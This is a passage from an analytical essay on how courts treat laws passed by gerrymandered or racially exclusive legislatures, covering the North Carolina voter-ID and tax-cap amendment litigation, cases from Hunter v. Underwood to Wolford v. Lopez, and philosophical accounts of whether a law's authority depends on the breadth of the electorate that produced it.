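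Some judges restricted what a badly districted legislature could do. In 1964 a federal court barred Connecticut's legislature from passing new laws until its members were elected from lawful districts. In a 1969 Utah case, a federal court distinguished the ordinary legislation needed "to keep a state government going" from legislators' attempts to preserve their own unlawful districts. An appeals court reversed that decision on other grounds, but the distinction reappeared in North Carolina.

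### Twenty-eight districts in North Carolina

North Carolina's legislature adopted new district maps in 2011. A federal court ruled in 2016 that 28 of the districts (nine in the Senate and nineteen in the House) were racial gerrymanders, meaning that the mapmakers had relied on race without adequate justification. The maps had too many districts with non-white majorities, which concentrated Black voters in some places and reduced their influence in others. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2017. Because changing one district alters its neighbours, the state had to redraw nearly 70 per cent of its districts.

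The federal court let the legislators elected in 2016 finish their terms. It left the question of whether they were usurpers to North Carolina's own courts. In the last days of the 2018 session, before voters could elect anyone from the new districts, the legislature proposed six amendments to the state constitution. An amendment needs approval from three-fifths of each house and then a majority of voters.

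Two of the proposals led to the lawsuit, one requiring voters to show photo identification and the other lowering the maximum state income tax rate from 10 to 7 per cent. The identification amendment passed with two votes more than it needed in the House and three more in the Senate. The tax amendment passed with one more than it needed in the House and four more in the Senate. In November 2018 about 55 per cent of voters approved the identification amendment and 57 per cent approved the tax amendment. In the same election, which used the redrawn districts, neither party won three-fifths of either house.

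The state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued that these legislators had no power to propose amendments. Its lawyer accepted that even an invalid legislature could pass budgets and respond to emergencies, according to Chapelboro's *Court considers voiding N Carolina constitutional changes*. The suit did not challenge other laws from 2017 and 2018, or two other amendments, one on crime victims and one on hunting and fishing.

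A trial judge struck down both amendments in 2019, finding that the legislature did not represent the people of North Carolina. An appeals court reversed that decision two to one in 2020. Donna Stroud, one of the judges in the majority, saw no logical way to limit the defect to one type of legislative act.

### The test of 2022

On 19 August 2022 the Supreme Court of North Carolina ruled four to three, with the Democratic justices in the majority. Justice Anita Earls rejected the claim that the legislators were usurpers, since that would have made everything they did after June 2017 void. She held that they were de facto officers whose ordinary laws stood, but that this status did not automatically validate their proposals to amend the constitution.

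Earls gave a practical reason for treating amendments differently from ordinary laws. A simple majority elected from lawful districts can repeal an ordinary law at its next session. An amendment is much harder to undo, and legislators could use one to protect themselves from the voters whose representation they had weakened. They have no urgent need to propose one before a lawfully elected legislature takes over, so limiting this power does not leave the state without law.

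Under the ruling, a court must first ask whether legislators who owed their seats to the gerrymander could have decided the vote. If they could not, the amendment stands. If they could, the court must strike it down when there is a substantial risk that it would do any of the following:

- protect legislators from being held to account by voters;
- continue the exclusion of a group of voters;
- intentionally discriminate against the same people as the gerrymander did.

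The two amendments easily met the first condition, because the court had to treat more than two-thirds of the legislators as affected and the margins were one to four votes. Earls sent the case back to the trial court to decide the rest.

The first condition is a better measure than a single score for the whole legislature because it tests whether the defect could have changed the result. The Arkansas separate coach law of 1891 passed the House so easily that a reasonable number of additional Black members would not have defeated it. However, the condition favors challengers because it depends on whether the affected members' votes could have changed the result, and doesn't require evidence that members from lawful districts would have voted differently.

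### Whether a popular vote cures the defect

Justice Phil Berger Jr. argued in dissent mainly that the people had already decided. The legislature had followed the required procedure, and more than two million people had then voted for each amendment. In his view, four judges were overriding the voters in the name of popular sovereignty.

The argument is stronger here than in most gerrymandering disputes because a statewide referendum has no districts, so the unlawful maps could not distort the count. Nor did anyone claim that officials had invented votes, as they did in Alabama in 1901. Earls answered that amending North Carolina's constitution requires both a legislative supermajority and a popular vote, and that citizens there cannot put an amendment on the ballot themselves. The people had chosen this procedure to slow themselves down, and under it voters can only accept or reject what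 the legislature proposes.

That answer shows why the legislature's role is still relevant despite the popular vote. It is a less convincing reason to discard the result, because two approvals are required to ensure that an amendment has broad support, and the voters gave direct evidence of that support.

Berger also questioned how far the limit would extend, since overriding the governor's veto also takes three-fifths of each house, and the legislature did that three times in the same session. In the 1930s, successive North Carolina legislatures with outdated districts had proposed nine amendments, all of which voters approved, and one such legislature had ratified an amendment to the U.S. Constitution in 1933. Earls replied that nobody had identified an earlier legislature that proposed amendments after courts had conclusively found so many of its districts unlawful. Berger disputed this,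 pointing to an amendment proposed by legislators elected in 2008 under a map that the state's highest court had already rejected.

### How the case has gone since

Republicans won a majority on the state supreme court in the 2022 election. In April 2023, in Holmes v. Moore, the new majority upheld the statute that put the identification requirement into effect. It found no proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the legislature had meant to discriminate. The same legislators had passed both the statute and the amendment.

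On 5 September 2025 a Wake County Superior Court panel of two Republican judges and one Democrat unanimously upheld both amendments (*Order*, 2025). The judges treated Holmes as controlling. They found that the identification amendment did not lengthen legislators' terms, change their districts or make them harder to remove, and that voters had relied on the rule through three elections. They thought the lower tax limit applied to everyone regardless of race, and considered the claim that it would gradually harm Black residents speculative.

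The panel openly doubted the 2022 test, and its reasoning fits that test poorly. Earls had asked for a "substantial risk", but the panel required the NAACP to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. It also did not separately analyse whether a voter identification rule would continue the exclusion of a group of voters, although under Earls's test that was enough to strike down an amendment, even without proof of intent. The finding on the tax limit would probably have been the same under either standard.

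The NAACP appealed, arguing that the lower courts had ignored the supreme court's instructions, according to Carolina Journal's *Lawmakers defend voter ID, tax cap amendments at 2nd-highest NC court*. Legislative leaders replied that Holmes had settled the matter. The appeals court heard the case on 28 October 2026, according to WWAY's *NAACP challenges NC voter ID law as unconstitutional and racially discriminatory* (2026). Judge Stroud, who had ruled against the NAACP in 2020, asked whether two new amendments on the ballot would make the dispute pointless.

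Nagem (2026) reports in *N.C. Voters Say Yes to Three State Constitutional Amendments* that voters approved those amendments on 3 November. One extends the identification requirement to postal ballots and won 60 per cent of the vote. The other lowers the maximum income tax rate to 3.5 per cent and won 62 per cent. Kokai (2026), in *Election could shut door on years-old NC voter ID, tax cap lawsuit*, expects this to end the case. Kokai works for the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank that has campaigned against the lawsuit, but the point about the new votes seems sound, because a later legislature proposed the new amendments and striking down the old ones would therefore change little. The appeals court had not ruled by mid-November.

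### Particular powers instead of all laws

Constitutions and courts have discounted only particular powers of a legislature, not the weight of all its statutes. Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment reduces a state's representation in Congress, and the North Carolina test covers constitutional amendments. The broadest measure, the Connecticut order of 1964, stopped all new legislation but left existing laws in force.

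In 1899 North Carolina's legislature, elected after the Democrats' armed white-supremacy campaign, segregated the state's trains. It also proposed a suffrage amendment imposing a literacy test and poll tax, which voters approved in 1900. If a court had found the legislature unlawfully elected and applied the 2022 test, it could have struck down the amendment, despite the popular vote, because it continued the exclusion of Black voters. The railway law would have stood because it was ordinary legislation.

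Weighting by franchise breadth would give both measures the same score. The court's approach is better suited to laws that remove voters, which the weighting tends to score too highly, but it does nothing about the segregation statutes. It also requires a court to find the election unlawful first, and Black citizens had little hope of that in 1898, the year of Williams v. Mississippi.

The courts' reason for leaving ordinary laws alone applies much less to a law's value as evidence than to its authority. Declaring every act of the 1899 legislature void would have disrupted taxes, contracts and criminal cases across North Carolina, but a researcher can give the railway law less weight as evidence of what people valued without disrupting any of them.

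## How do courts treat old laws made by excluding or targeting people?

American courts judge old discriminatory laws mainly by why lawmakers passed them, and hardly ever by how many people could vote for those lawmakers. Courts consider these laws when someone challenges one that has a racist origin and is still in force. They also consider laws that lapsed long ago, because the U.S. Supreme Court now decides some constitutional questions by looking for a national tradition, and lawyers cite old statutes as evidence of one. Arguments about who could vote have appeared mostly in disputes over tradition, and mostly in dissents.

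### The test of purpose

In Williams v. Mississippi (1898), the Court treated a constitutional convention's racist aim as largely irrelevant. By the late 1970s, it had made purpose the central question. Someone who challenges a racially neutral law must first show that race was a substantial reason for passing it, meaning that lawmakers acted at least partly because the law would harm a racial group, not merely in spite of that harm. Speeches, the sequence of events and the law's effects can serve as evidence. The state can still save the law by showing that lawmakers would have passed it without the racial reason.

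When the text of a law classifies people by race, courts don't have to investigate whether lawmakers intended to discriminate. In Loving v. Virginia (1967), the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's Racial Integrity Act because it classified people by race.

Hunter v. Underwood (1985) is the main case on laws with neutral wording but a racist origin. Alabama's 1901 constitution took the vote from anyone convicted of a crime "involving moral turpitude", a vague phrase that covered many minor offences. The challengers, one Black and one white, had lost the vote for passing bad cheques. In two of the state's largest counties, Black residents were at least 1.7 times as likely as white residents to lose the vote for offences that did not lead to prison.

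Alabama argued that the delegates of 1901 had also wanted to disenfranchise poor white men. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that this did not excuse the plan to exclude Black voters. The state also relied on the exception for crime in Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, but Rehnquist held that the exception did not permit deliberate racial discrimination. The Court struck down the rule because it had a racist purpose and still had a racist effect.

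If breadth is measured by who could legally vote, franchise-breadth weighting would have missed this rule, as it misses Mississippi's constitution, because nearly every man in Alabama had the legal right to vote when the state chose its delegates. The purpose test can also single out one clause and leave the rest of the constitution in force, which the weighting cannot do.

However, the purpose test depends on evidence of motive. Alabama's and Mississippi's delegates boasted about their motives, but a court has much less evidence when lawmakers are as careful as Louisiana's suffrage committee of 1921, which kept no minutes. The proposed weighting needs only voter figures, so it can be applied without evidence of motive.

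### Whether a later amendment cures the origin

Rehnquist did not decide whether Alabama's rule would be valid if the state passed it again without the racist motive. The law review article *Unconstitutionally Illegitimate Discrimination* discusses what should happen when a state re-enacts such a rule to cure it. Alabama did roughly that about a decade after *Hunter*, when it adopted a new moral-turpitude rule that covered only felonies. Early challenges to the new rule failed.

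Mississippi's case is harder because the state never replaced its rule. The convention of 1890 took the vote from men convicted of any of nine crimes that its delegates associated with Black people. Voters removed burglary from the list in 1950 and added murder and rape in 1968, but the other eight original crimes remain. Roy Harness, a Black Mississippian with a forgery conviction, challenged their inclusion.

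The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against Harness in 2022. It accepted that the original list had a racist aim, but held that the two amendments had re-enacted the whole list, so Harness had to prove a racist purpose in the later votes. It also held that Mississippi would have adopted the list even without a racist aim, citing as evidence that legislators and a state task force had considered changing the list in the 1980s and left it alone.

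The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2023. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson (2023) dissented in *Harness v. Watson*, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. Jackson pointed out that voters in 1950 could only remove burglary or leave the list unchanged, and that voters in 1968 could only add murder and rape or leave it unchanged. No ballot ever let them remove the other eight crimes. On the appeals court's second ground, Jackson argued that Mississippi had to show what the convention of 1890 would have done without its racist aim, and that discussions held ninety years later, which changed nothing, could not show this.

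Jackson is more persuasive on both arguments, though legislators in 1968 could have put the whole list before the voters and chose not to. Their choice is some evidence of that legislature's views, but it is a weak substitute for a vote on the eight crimes.

The weighting would distinguish the 1950 amendment from the 1968 one, which neither the appeals court nor Jackson did. The electorate of 1950 still excluded nearly all Black Mississippians, but by 1968 most Black adults there had registered. If an amendment can cure a law's origin at all, the 1968 one is a much better candidate, although even a broad electorate cannot endorse something that is not on the ballot.

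### The jury rule of 1898

Louisiana's convention of 1898, which wrote the grandfather clause, also let nine of twelve jurors convict a defendant of a serious crime. States could no longer bar Black men from juries by law, so a few might serve, but the new rule let the other jurors outvote up to three of them. A new state constitution in 1974 raised the required number to ten. Evangelisto Ramos received a life sentence for murder after two of the twelve jurors voted to acquit.

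In Ramos v. Louisiana (2020), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Sixth Amendment requires a unanimous verdict for a serious crime. Justice Neil Gorsuch described the racist history of the rules in Louisiana and Oregon that allowed non-unanimous verdicts. But the decision rested on what trial by jury meant when the states ratified the amendment, so it would also have applied to a rule without that history.

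The justices still disagreed about whether the history mattered. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called a racist motive deplorable but thought it irrelevant to the constitutional question, and he noted that Louisiana had readopted the rule in 1974. Sotomayor replied in a separate opinion that a legislature might free a law from its past by confronting that past when it re-enacts the law, but that neither state had done so. In 2018 Louisiana's voters had abolished the rule for new crimes, with about 64 per cent in favour.

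A weighting based on registered breadth would have heavily discounted the original rule, since the convention scores only about 0.14. It would have given the 1974 version far more weight, because Black Louisianans could vote by then. That supports Alito's point about re-adoption. Sotomayor's condition is harder to meet, since a broad electorate can approve a long constitution without anyone discussing where one of its jury rules came from.

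### Taint as a reason to look more closely

Courts have no settled way to decide when an old policy matters to a newer one. *Discriminatory Taint* (Murray, 2022) proposes a method based on continuity. A court would establish how the earlier policy worked, then look for signs that its core had survived in the later one. One of Murray's examples is a city that closes its swimming pools, citing safety and cost, after a court orders it to stop segregating them.

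Murray treats taint as a reason to suspect the later policy, not as proof that it is invalid. The state can clear the policy by showing that it no longer has any meaningful disparate impact, meaning a heavier effect on one racial group. Otherwise, the state must explain why it cannot remove the disparity and why its need for this particular policy outweighs the harm.

Mississippi's list would clearly count as tainted under this approach, because eight of its crimes have been on it since 1890. The state would then have to address the list's present effects, and Jackson notes that it still keeps thousands of Black Mississippians from voting. Harness would not have to prove what anyone intended in 1968, since Murray accepts that the later decision-makers may have had entirely good motives.

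The usual objection is that past discrimination should not condemn a lawful policy forever, like original sin. Murray answers this fairly well by giving the state a real chance to justify the policy. It is harder to decide how much continuity is enough to tie a policy to its discriminatory past when a legislature has changed its wording, scope and penalties.

Tracing a law's continuity with earlier ones would also help where weighting by the breadth of the franchise works badly. North Carolina's school acts of 1921, for example, gained weight from white women's votes but continued a system of segregation from the previous century. That history would give a researcher a reason to distrust the acts that does not depend on turnout.

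### Hawaii and the Louisiana statute of 1865

Since New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen (2022), a government that restricts the carrying of guns has had to show that the restriction fits the nation's historical tradition. It usually does so by citing similar old laws. Courts consider how many places had such laws, how widely people accepted them, and whether they restricted guns in a similar way and for a similar reason.

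In response to Bruen, Hawaii barred people with gun licences from carrying guns into shops, petrol stations and other private property open to the public without express permission. Owners everywhere may ban guns from their premises, but Hawaii made a ban the default when an owner gives no instruction. To defend the law, its lawyers cited colonial statutes about carrying guns on other people's land and several laws passed after the Civil War.

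One was an 1865 Louisiana statute, part of that state's Black Code, that made it illegal to carry guns "on the premises or plantations of any citizen" without the owner's consent. Hawaii's lawyer, Neal Katyal, called it a "dead ringer" for the modern law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Perversity of Citing The Black Codes To Defend Gun-Control Laws* (2026), a critical post on a blog written mostly by law professors. The post says lawyers would not cite such a statute in any other kind of case.

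On 25 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Hawaii's law in *Wolford v. Lopez*. Alito, who wrote the majority opinion, thought most of the colonial statutes were too different from Hawaii's law because they dealt with poaching on farmland. He gave the Louisiana statute no weight, whatever its origin, because it was neither widespread nor widely accepted.

Alito's next reason did concern the statute's origin. The statute helped to disarm Black people when they badly needed to defend themselves. The Republicans in Congress who drafted the Fourteenth Amendment knew how much the right to self-defense mattered to Black people. Alito therefore found it absurd to use a "tainted artifact" of the Black Code to work out what the right to bear arms originally meant.

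Before the decision, Pete Patterson made a similar case in *The Black Codes must not define America's fundamental freedoms*. He represented a gun-rights group that supported the challengers. The article quotes a newspaper of the time that described Louisiana's legislature as almost entirely men who had recently fought the federal government. Patterson also argues that a state with a real tradition behind it would cite that tradition's ordinary laws and would not need a Black Code. This is a good reason to doubt Hawaii's evidence, but it doesn't settle how courts should treat a Black Code that matches ordinary laws.

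### Barrett on why Louisiana passed it

In a concurrence in the same case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued that the Louisiana statute failed an ordinary part of the Bruen test, because Louisiana and Hawaii had restricted guns for different reasons. She thus avoided the question of whether a Black Code can ever be legitimate evidence.

The statute's text did not mention race. Three local governments in Louisiana had already passed openly racial rules in 1865, including a ban on Black people carrying weapons without authorisation. State legislators feared a backlash from Congress, so they chose subtler wording. White landowners wanted labour, and freed people who could hunt and fish for food had less need to work on plantations. A rule against carrying guns on other people's land took away some of that independence and made it harder for Black residents to protect themselves from attack.

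Hawaii had no such aim, so Barrett concluded that the two laws were not relevantly similar. Her reasoning implies, though she did not say so, that an old law with a racist aim could support only a modern law with the same aim, which would violate the Fourteenth Amendment. Such old laws would therefore never help a state defend a modern law, and courts would not need a separate rule for laws tainted by racism.

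The result depends on how broadly a judge describes a law's aim. Jackson, dissenting in Wolford with Sotomayor, said that the Louisiana statute was a rule against poaching and armed trespass, like the colonial ones, although Louisiana's legislators had adopted it with a discriminatory motive. Barrett replied that the reason for stopping people from hunting mattered, because colonial legislatures wanted to prevent damage and injury, while Louisiana's wanted to force people back to the plantations.

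### Jackson's demand for a principle

Jackson objected that the majority had rejected a Black Code as evidence without explaining which history counts. She did not argue that courts must accept such laws. She described two ways a Black Code could have violated the Constitution. A state might have had the power to pass a particular gun rule but aimed it at Black people, violating the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Or the rule might have violated the Second Amendment no matter whom it applied to. Jackson argued that only a rule of the second kind should be excluded from the evidence about the Second Amendment's limits.

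There was some evidence that a rule like Louisiana's did not have to target Black people. In 1866, General Daniel Sickles ended South Carolina's ban on gun possession by Black people and declared that all loyal inhabitants had a right to bear arms. Under the same order, nobody of any race had a right to carry a gun onto private land without consent. One general's order from another state is thin evidence of what the whole country thought, but Alito did not discuss it.

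Jackson also listed situations that a rule against tainted laws would have to address. Some laws are neutrally worded but have a racist history. Others had innocent aims, but officials enforced them in a discriminatory way. Lawmakers may have had several motives for passing a law, only one of them racial. Hostility to Catholics shaped some old statutes, and Jackson asked whether those should be struck down too.

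She quoted Alito's dissent in Ramos against him, because he had written there that a racist motive was irrelevant. But later in 2020, in a case about a Montana rule with anti-Catholic roots, Alito wrote that he had lost that argument and would now treat original motive as relevant. This weakens the charge of inconsistency, as does the fact that he also had a reason in Wolford that did not depend on motive.

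In Dorf on Law's *What Weight, If Any, Should Be Given Racist Laws*, Michael Dorf, a law professor who wrote a 2012 article on "tainted law", supports Jackson's demand. Dorf reads the majority as treating the Black Codes as vile exceptions to a history that judges can otherwise rely on. But when the states adopted the Constitution, fewer than half of them prohibited slavery, and three of those were still ending it gradually. Dorf warns that if judges had to discount every law tainted by inequality, they would have no history left to use.

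It can still be right to exclude the worst laws. A judge can reject a statute written to force people back into near-slavery without rejecting every statute from a society that had slaves. But the judge needs evidence about that particular statute, as Barrett supplied, and cannot rely on the general injustice of the period.

The problem also extends to the text of the Constitution. Reformers usually compare current practice with an accepted standard, and Legal History Blog's *Seidman on America's Racial Stain* (2022) presents an essay on what they should do when racism has tainted that standard. In the essay, *America's Racial Stain*, Seidman (2022) argues that constitutional law is too entangled in the history of racism to free itself, and sees more promise in political leaders who can give the Constitution's ideals a better meaning.

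### How the weighting would score the same laws

The table gives estimates of formal breadth, counting women among the governed adults. New Jersey's figure is based on the assumption that about two-thirds of white men met the colony's property requirement.

| Law | What the courts decided | Formal breadth |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey law on guns on others' land, 1771 | Too unlike Hawaii's law (2026) | about 0.3 |
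| Louisiana law on guns on others' land, 1865 | No weight as evidence (2026) | 0.25 at most |
| Fourteenth Amendment, 1868 | Still binding | about 0.33 |
| Mississippi's list of crimes, 1890 | Valid after later amendments (2022) | about 0.50 |
| Louisiana's jury rule, 1898 | Invalid, whatever its origin (2020) | about 0.50 |
| Alabama's moral-turpitude rule, 1901 | Invalid because of its purpose and effect (1985) | about 0.50 |

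The weighting would give the Louisiana statute of 1865 little weight, which is what Alito thinks it deserves. But it would give nearly as little to New Jersey's law, which had nothing to do with forcing freed people to work, and not much more to the Fourteenth Amendment. The Second Amendment probably scores below 0.3 as well. Because these old texts all have similar weights, the weighting would hardly change how a judge compares them. The three laws that white delegates wrote to weaken Black citizens get the highest scores.

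Hawaii also cited a ban on deadly weapons that King Kamehameha III issued in 1833. No electorate chose the king, so the ban would score zero under the proposal. The U.S. Supreme Court disregarded it for a different reason, which was that local traditions cannot change the meaning of a national right. Bruen's requirement that a law be widespread is a kind of breadth, but it depends on how many places had the law rather than how many people could vote there.

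### Dobbs and the votes women did not have

The dissent in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization (2022), the case that ended the constitutional right to abortion, comes closer than any other Supreme Court opinion to weighting laws by the breadth of the electorate behind them. Justice Alito's majority opinion held that the Fourteenth Amendment protects a right the Constitution doesn't list only if that right has deep roots in the nation's history. By 1868, when the states ratified the amendment, 28 of the 37 states had made abortion a crime at every stage of pregnancy.

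Justices Stephen Breyer, Sotomayor and Elena Kagan objected in a joint dissent that the "people" had not ratified the Fourteenth Amendment: "Men did." Women could not vote for the legislators who passed the abortion statutes either. The dissenters thought it unsurprising that men in 1868 had not seen how important control over pregnancy was to women's liberty, and they saw no reason to let those men's views permanently define liberty. In a passage that Jackson quotes in Wolford, the legal scholar Reva Siegel objects more generally that judges who look only to history give extra importance to laws from a time when women and people of colour had no part in making them.

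Alito replied that Dobbs returned abortion to elected legislatures, which women could now influence by voting, lobbying and running for office. In Mississippi, whose ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks was at issue, women were about 51.5 per cent of the population and 55.5 per cent of those who voted in November 2020. This is a good argument for the authority of a modern abortion law, but it does not make the statutes of 1868 better evidence of what women then valued.

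Another reply to the dissent is that if women's exclusion weakens the abortion statutes, it equally weakens the Fourteenth Amendment, which any constitutional right to abortion depended on. The dissenters could answer that the amendment is binding whoever ratified it, and that exclusion matters only when judges use the views of 1868 to interpret its general words. That answer separates a law's authority from its value as evidence, and it seems sound. It also limits the dissent's argument to interpretation, so the argument gives no reason to obey a law less because its electorate was narrow.

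Nobody can be sure how women would have voted in 1868. Several early campaigners for women's suffrage condemned abortion, though they often blamed men for it and did not necessarily want to punish women. An electorate that included women might still have passed similar abortion laws, just as one that included Black voters might still have passed segregation laws in states where those voters were a small minority. The dissenters' argument holds either way, because their point was that statutes passed by men could not establish what women thought.

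The weighting supports the dissent's distrust of the old statutes, which could score 0.50 at most. It also supports Alito's reply on formal breadth, because nearly all adults in Mississippi could legally vote for the legislature that passed the fifteen-week ban in 2018. The contrast disappears on effective breadth. About 720,000 of the state's roughly 2.27 million adults voted for governor in November 2015, when that legislature was also elected, so the ban scores 0.32. A Northern state in the 1860s where three-quarters of men voted would score 0.38, although no women could vote there.

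## Does a law's authority depend on who could vote for its makers?

A law's authority probably depends on who could vote for its makers, but not in proportion to how many could. The main democratic reason to obey a law one disagrees with is that everyone had an equal say in it. That reason does not apply at all to a person who had no say, however many others voted. The breadth of the electorate is a somewhat better reason to treat a law as evidence of what people value than to obey it, although the best-known mathematical argument for trusting large electorates does not hold when voters share a prejudice.

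### An equal say

A state can enforce only one version of a law, even when its citizens disagree about it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why she should put up with the result. She can object that a few hundred legislators made the decision and she was not among them, and that nobody gave extra weight to the legislators who agreed with her. Waldron thinks a reasonably fair democracy can answer both objections. She had the same vote as everyone else when citizens chose the legislators, and each legislator's vote then counted equally under majority rule, since giving her a larger say would have meant giving somebody else a smaller one.

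Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, bases the duty to obey the law on what he calls public equality. Because people disagree about justice, they need a way of treating one another as equals that everyone can recognise, and an equal say in making law is a large part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains that, on this view, a citizen who ignores a law because she thinks it unjust claims a greater right than her fellow citizens to decide how they all live.

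If registrars refused to register a Black Virginian to vote in 1923, neither argument gives that person a reason to obey the Racial Integrity Act of 1924. Waldron limits his argument to societies where elections work reasonably well and most members care about one another's rights. The Jim Crow South met neither condition.

### Does authority come in degrees?

The formula can measure authority only if authority comes in degrees, so that a law could have three-tenths of it. Waldron accepts that no electoral system is perfect and requires only that a procedure be reasonably fair, and fairer than the available alternatives. This standard allows a ranking of procedures and a threshold, but it gives no partial authority to a law made by a procedure that falls below the threshold.

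Christiano's view fits a sliding scale even less well. Suppose a legislature bars one blameless citizen from voting in an election or two. Christiano argues that this decision has no authority at all, because it openly violates the equality that gives democratic decisions their authority. If a million adults could vote for that legislature, the formula would give its decision a weight of 1. Using the electorate left after the ban would lower the weight only to 0.999999.

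The political theorist Corey Brettschneider thinks instead that a law's democratic origin always counts for something, though an injustice in the law can outweigh it. His view suits the formula better because it treats authority as a quantity. Christiano replies that if a democratic origin always had weight, it would surely outweigh one citizen's loss of one or two votes, yet people think a decision to take those votes away should not stand. This reply is strong for laws that take away the vote, but it matters less for an ordinary tax law, where the injustice lies in who could vote and not in what the law does. Even Brettschneider's view does not imply that a law's authority should fall in exact proportion to the number of people excluded.

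Equal standing does give the fraction another meaning, as the share of people a law binds. In the invented state of 1,000 adults with 290 on the rolls, an otherwise fair law might fully bind those 290 and not bind the other 710, instead of binding all 1,000 at a strength of 0.29. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, uses the term "authority gaps" for laws that a state makes and enforces but that do not morally bind the people they supposedly govern. The share still does little to show whether a law binds a particular person.

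It also matters which definition of breadth the fraction uses. Effective breadth worked best on Jim Crow laws, but it is a poor measure of authority because it leaves out people who were free to vote and chose not to, even though they had a say. The fraction should count everyone who was truly free to vote, but no historical record gives that number.

Taken alone, the argument from equal standing also implies that most American women had no duty to obey the law before 1920. This is less absurd than it sounds if enforcement and obedience are separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a state is justified in enforcing its rules from whether its subjects have a duty to obey them. Mississippi could be justified in punishing murder in 1900 even if its Black residents had no duty to obey its legislature, and they had a duty not to murder whatever the legislature did.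 The loss of authority matters more for rules that create new duties, such as taxes or licensing requirements.

### Authority without an equal say

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought authority should serve the people subject to it. As Rondel (2012) explains in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Raz held that a person normally has authority over someone else if following the directives would bring that other person's actions more in line with the reasons they already have than deciding alone would. In Waldron's example, a driver who wants to travel safely and quickly will probably do better by obeying New Jersey's speed limits than by guessing the right speed on each stretch of road. Raz also compares authority to advice. An investor has a reason to follow a financial expert who makes the right decision in 20 per cent more cases than the investor does alone.

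Democracy has no special status in Raz's account. He wrote that democracy's legitimacy depends "on its ability to deliver sound decisions". A speed limit can therefore bind everyone, including people who were denied the vote, and a segregation law may have no authority over anyone even if all adults could vote for the legislature that passed it.

Raz's test matches later moral judgement much better than the weighting does. Britain's ban on the slave trade scores only about 0.02 on effective breadth, but people who obeyed it were acting on a reason they already had, since slavery was wrong. Kentucky's separate-coach law of 1892 scores about 0.50 on formal breadth, but it could not have helped anyone act on a good reason, because there was no good reason to humiliate Black passengers.

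However, Raz's test requires someone to decide which laws are sound, whereas the weighting was attractive because it needed only voter figures. Rondel objects that citizens reasonably disagree about which policies are best and who counts as an expert, so a government cannot justify coercing them just by saying its decisions are good. Rondel accepts that good results may explain part of democracy's authority but thinks fair procedures must explain some of it too. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* likewise argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledged that many readers found his account implausible and that it might seem too thin, and he modified parts of it.

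The objection is persuasive for ordinary disagreements, such as how high a tax should be. It is weaker for segregation, where both the procedure and the result were unfair, so both approaches lead to the same conclusion.

For Raz, a broad electorate can still be an indirect sign that a law is sound. He noted that people sometimes cannot appreciate the plight of a class they do not belong to, which is a reason to let members of that class take part in decisions about them. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that sharing political power more widely forces governments to consider more people's interests. The cuts to Black schools after disenfranchisement are what we would expect if Mill was right. But these are reasons to include the people a law affects, and an electorate can double in size without including them.

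### What a larger electorate reveals

A law can be evidence of what people wanted or evidence that they were right. The case for weighting laws by the breadth of the electorate is simpler when they are evidence of what people wanted, because a broader electorate leaves out fewer people's wishes.

Even when everyone can vote, though, the count doesn't record voters' reasons or how strongly they feel. Raz pointed out that a voter may oppose capital punishment because it is wrong, but the system counts the vote only because the voter cast it. If 700 people slightly prefer separate railway cars and 300 hate them, a full electorate may produce a segregation law with a weight of 1.

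The argument that large electorates are likely to be right comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. His jury theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct option, votes sincerely and judges independently of the others. If each of three voters has a probability $p$ of being right, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

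$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.6$, this is $0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$, so three voters together do better than one alone. The table shows the results with more voters, and with voters who are each right only 40 per cent of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if $p = 0.6$ | Majority is right if $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

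Large electorates are reliable even when each voter is only slightly better than a coin. For 10,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the probability that a majority is right is about 97.7 per cent. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97 per cent, which is too high.)

The theorem is a poor basis for the weighting even if all its assumptions hold, because it depends on the number of voters rather than their share of the population. About 210,000 people voted for governor of Virginia in 1921. If each had a 51 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, their majority would almost certainly have been right. The formula gives such an electorate a weight of 0.18, a discount the theorem does not justify.

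The assumptions did not hold in Virginia, of course. Voters read the same newspapers, heard the same sermons and tried to persuade one another. Even a little shared influence matters a great deal. Suppose the correlation between any two voters' judgements is only 0.01, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always agree. The judgements of 10,000 voters then carry about as much information as those of 100 independent voters:

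$$\frac{10{,}000}{1 + 9{,}999 \times 0.01} \approx 99$$

If each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority's chance of being right falls from 97.7 per cent to about 58 per cent.

The assumption that voters are usually right also fails when voters are prejudiced. Rondel quotes the philosopher David Estlund, who points out that people with systematically racist views could easily do worse than a coin flip on questions about race. Adding more such voters makes the majority less reliable, as the last column of the table shows.

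Suppose three white voters each have a 40 per cent chance of judging correctly whether separate cars would harm Black passengers. Their majority is right 35 per cent of the time. Adding two more white voters with the same prejudice lowers that to 32 per cent. Adding two Black voters instead, who are each right 90 per cent of the time because they have sat in the smoking car, raises it to 70 per cent. If five adults live under the law, both additions raise breadth from 0.6 to 1, so the formula gives them the same score.

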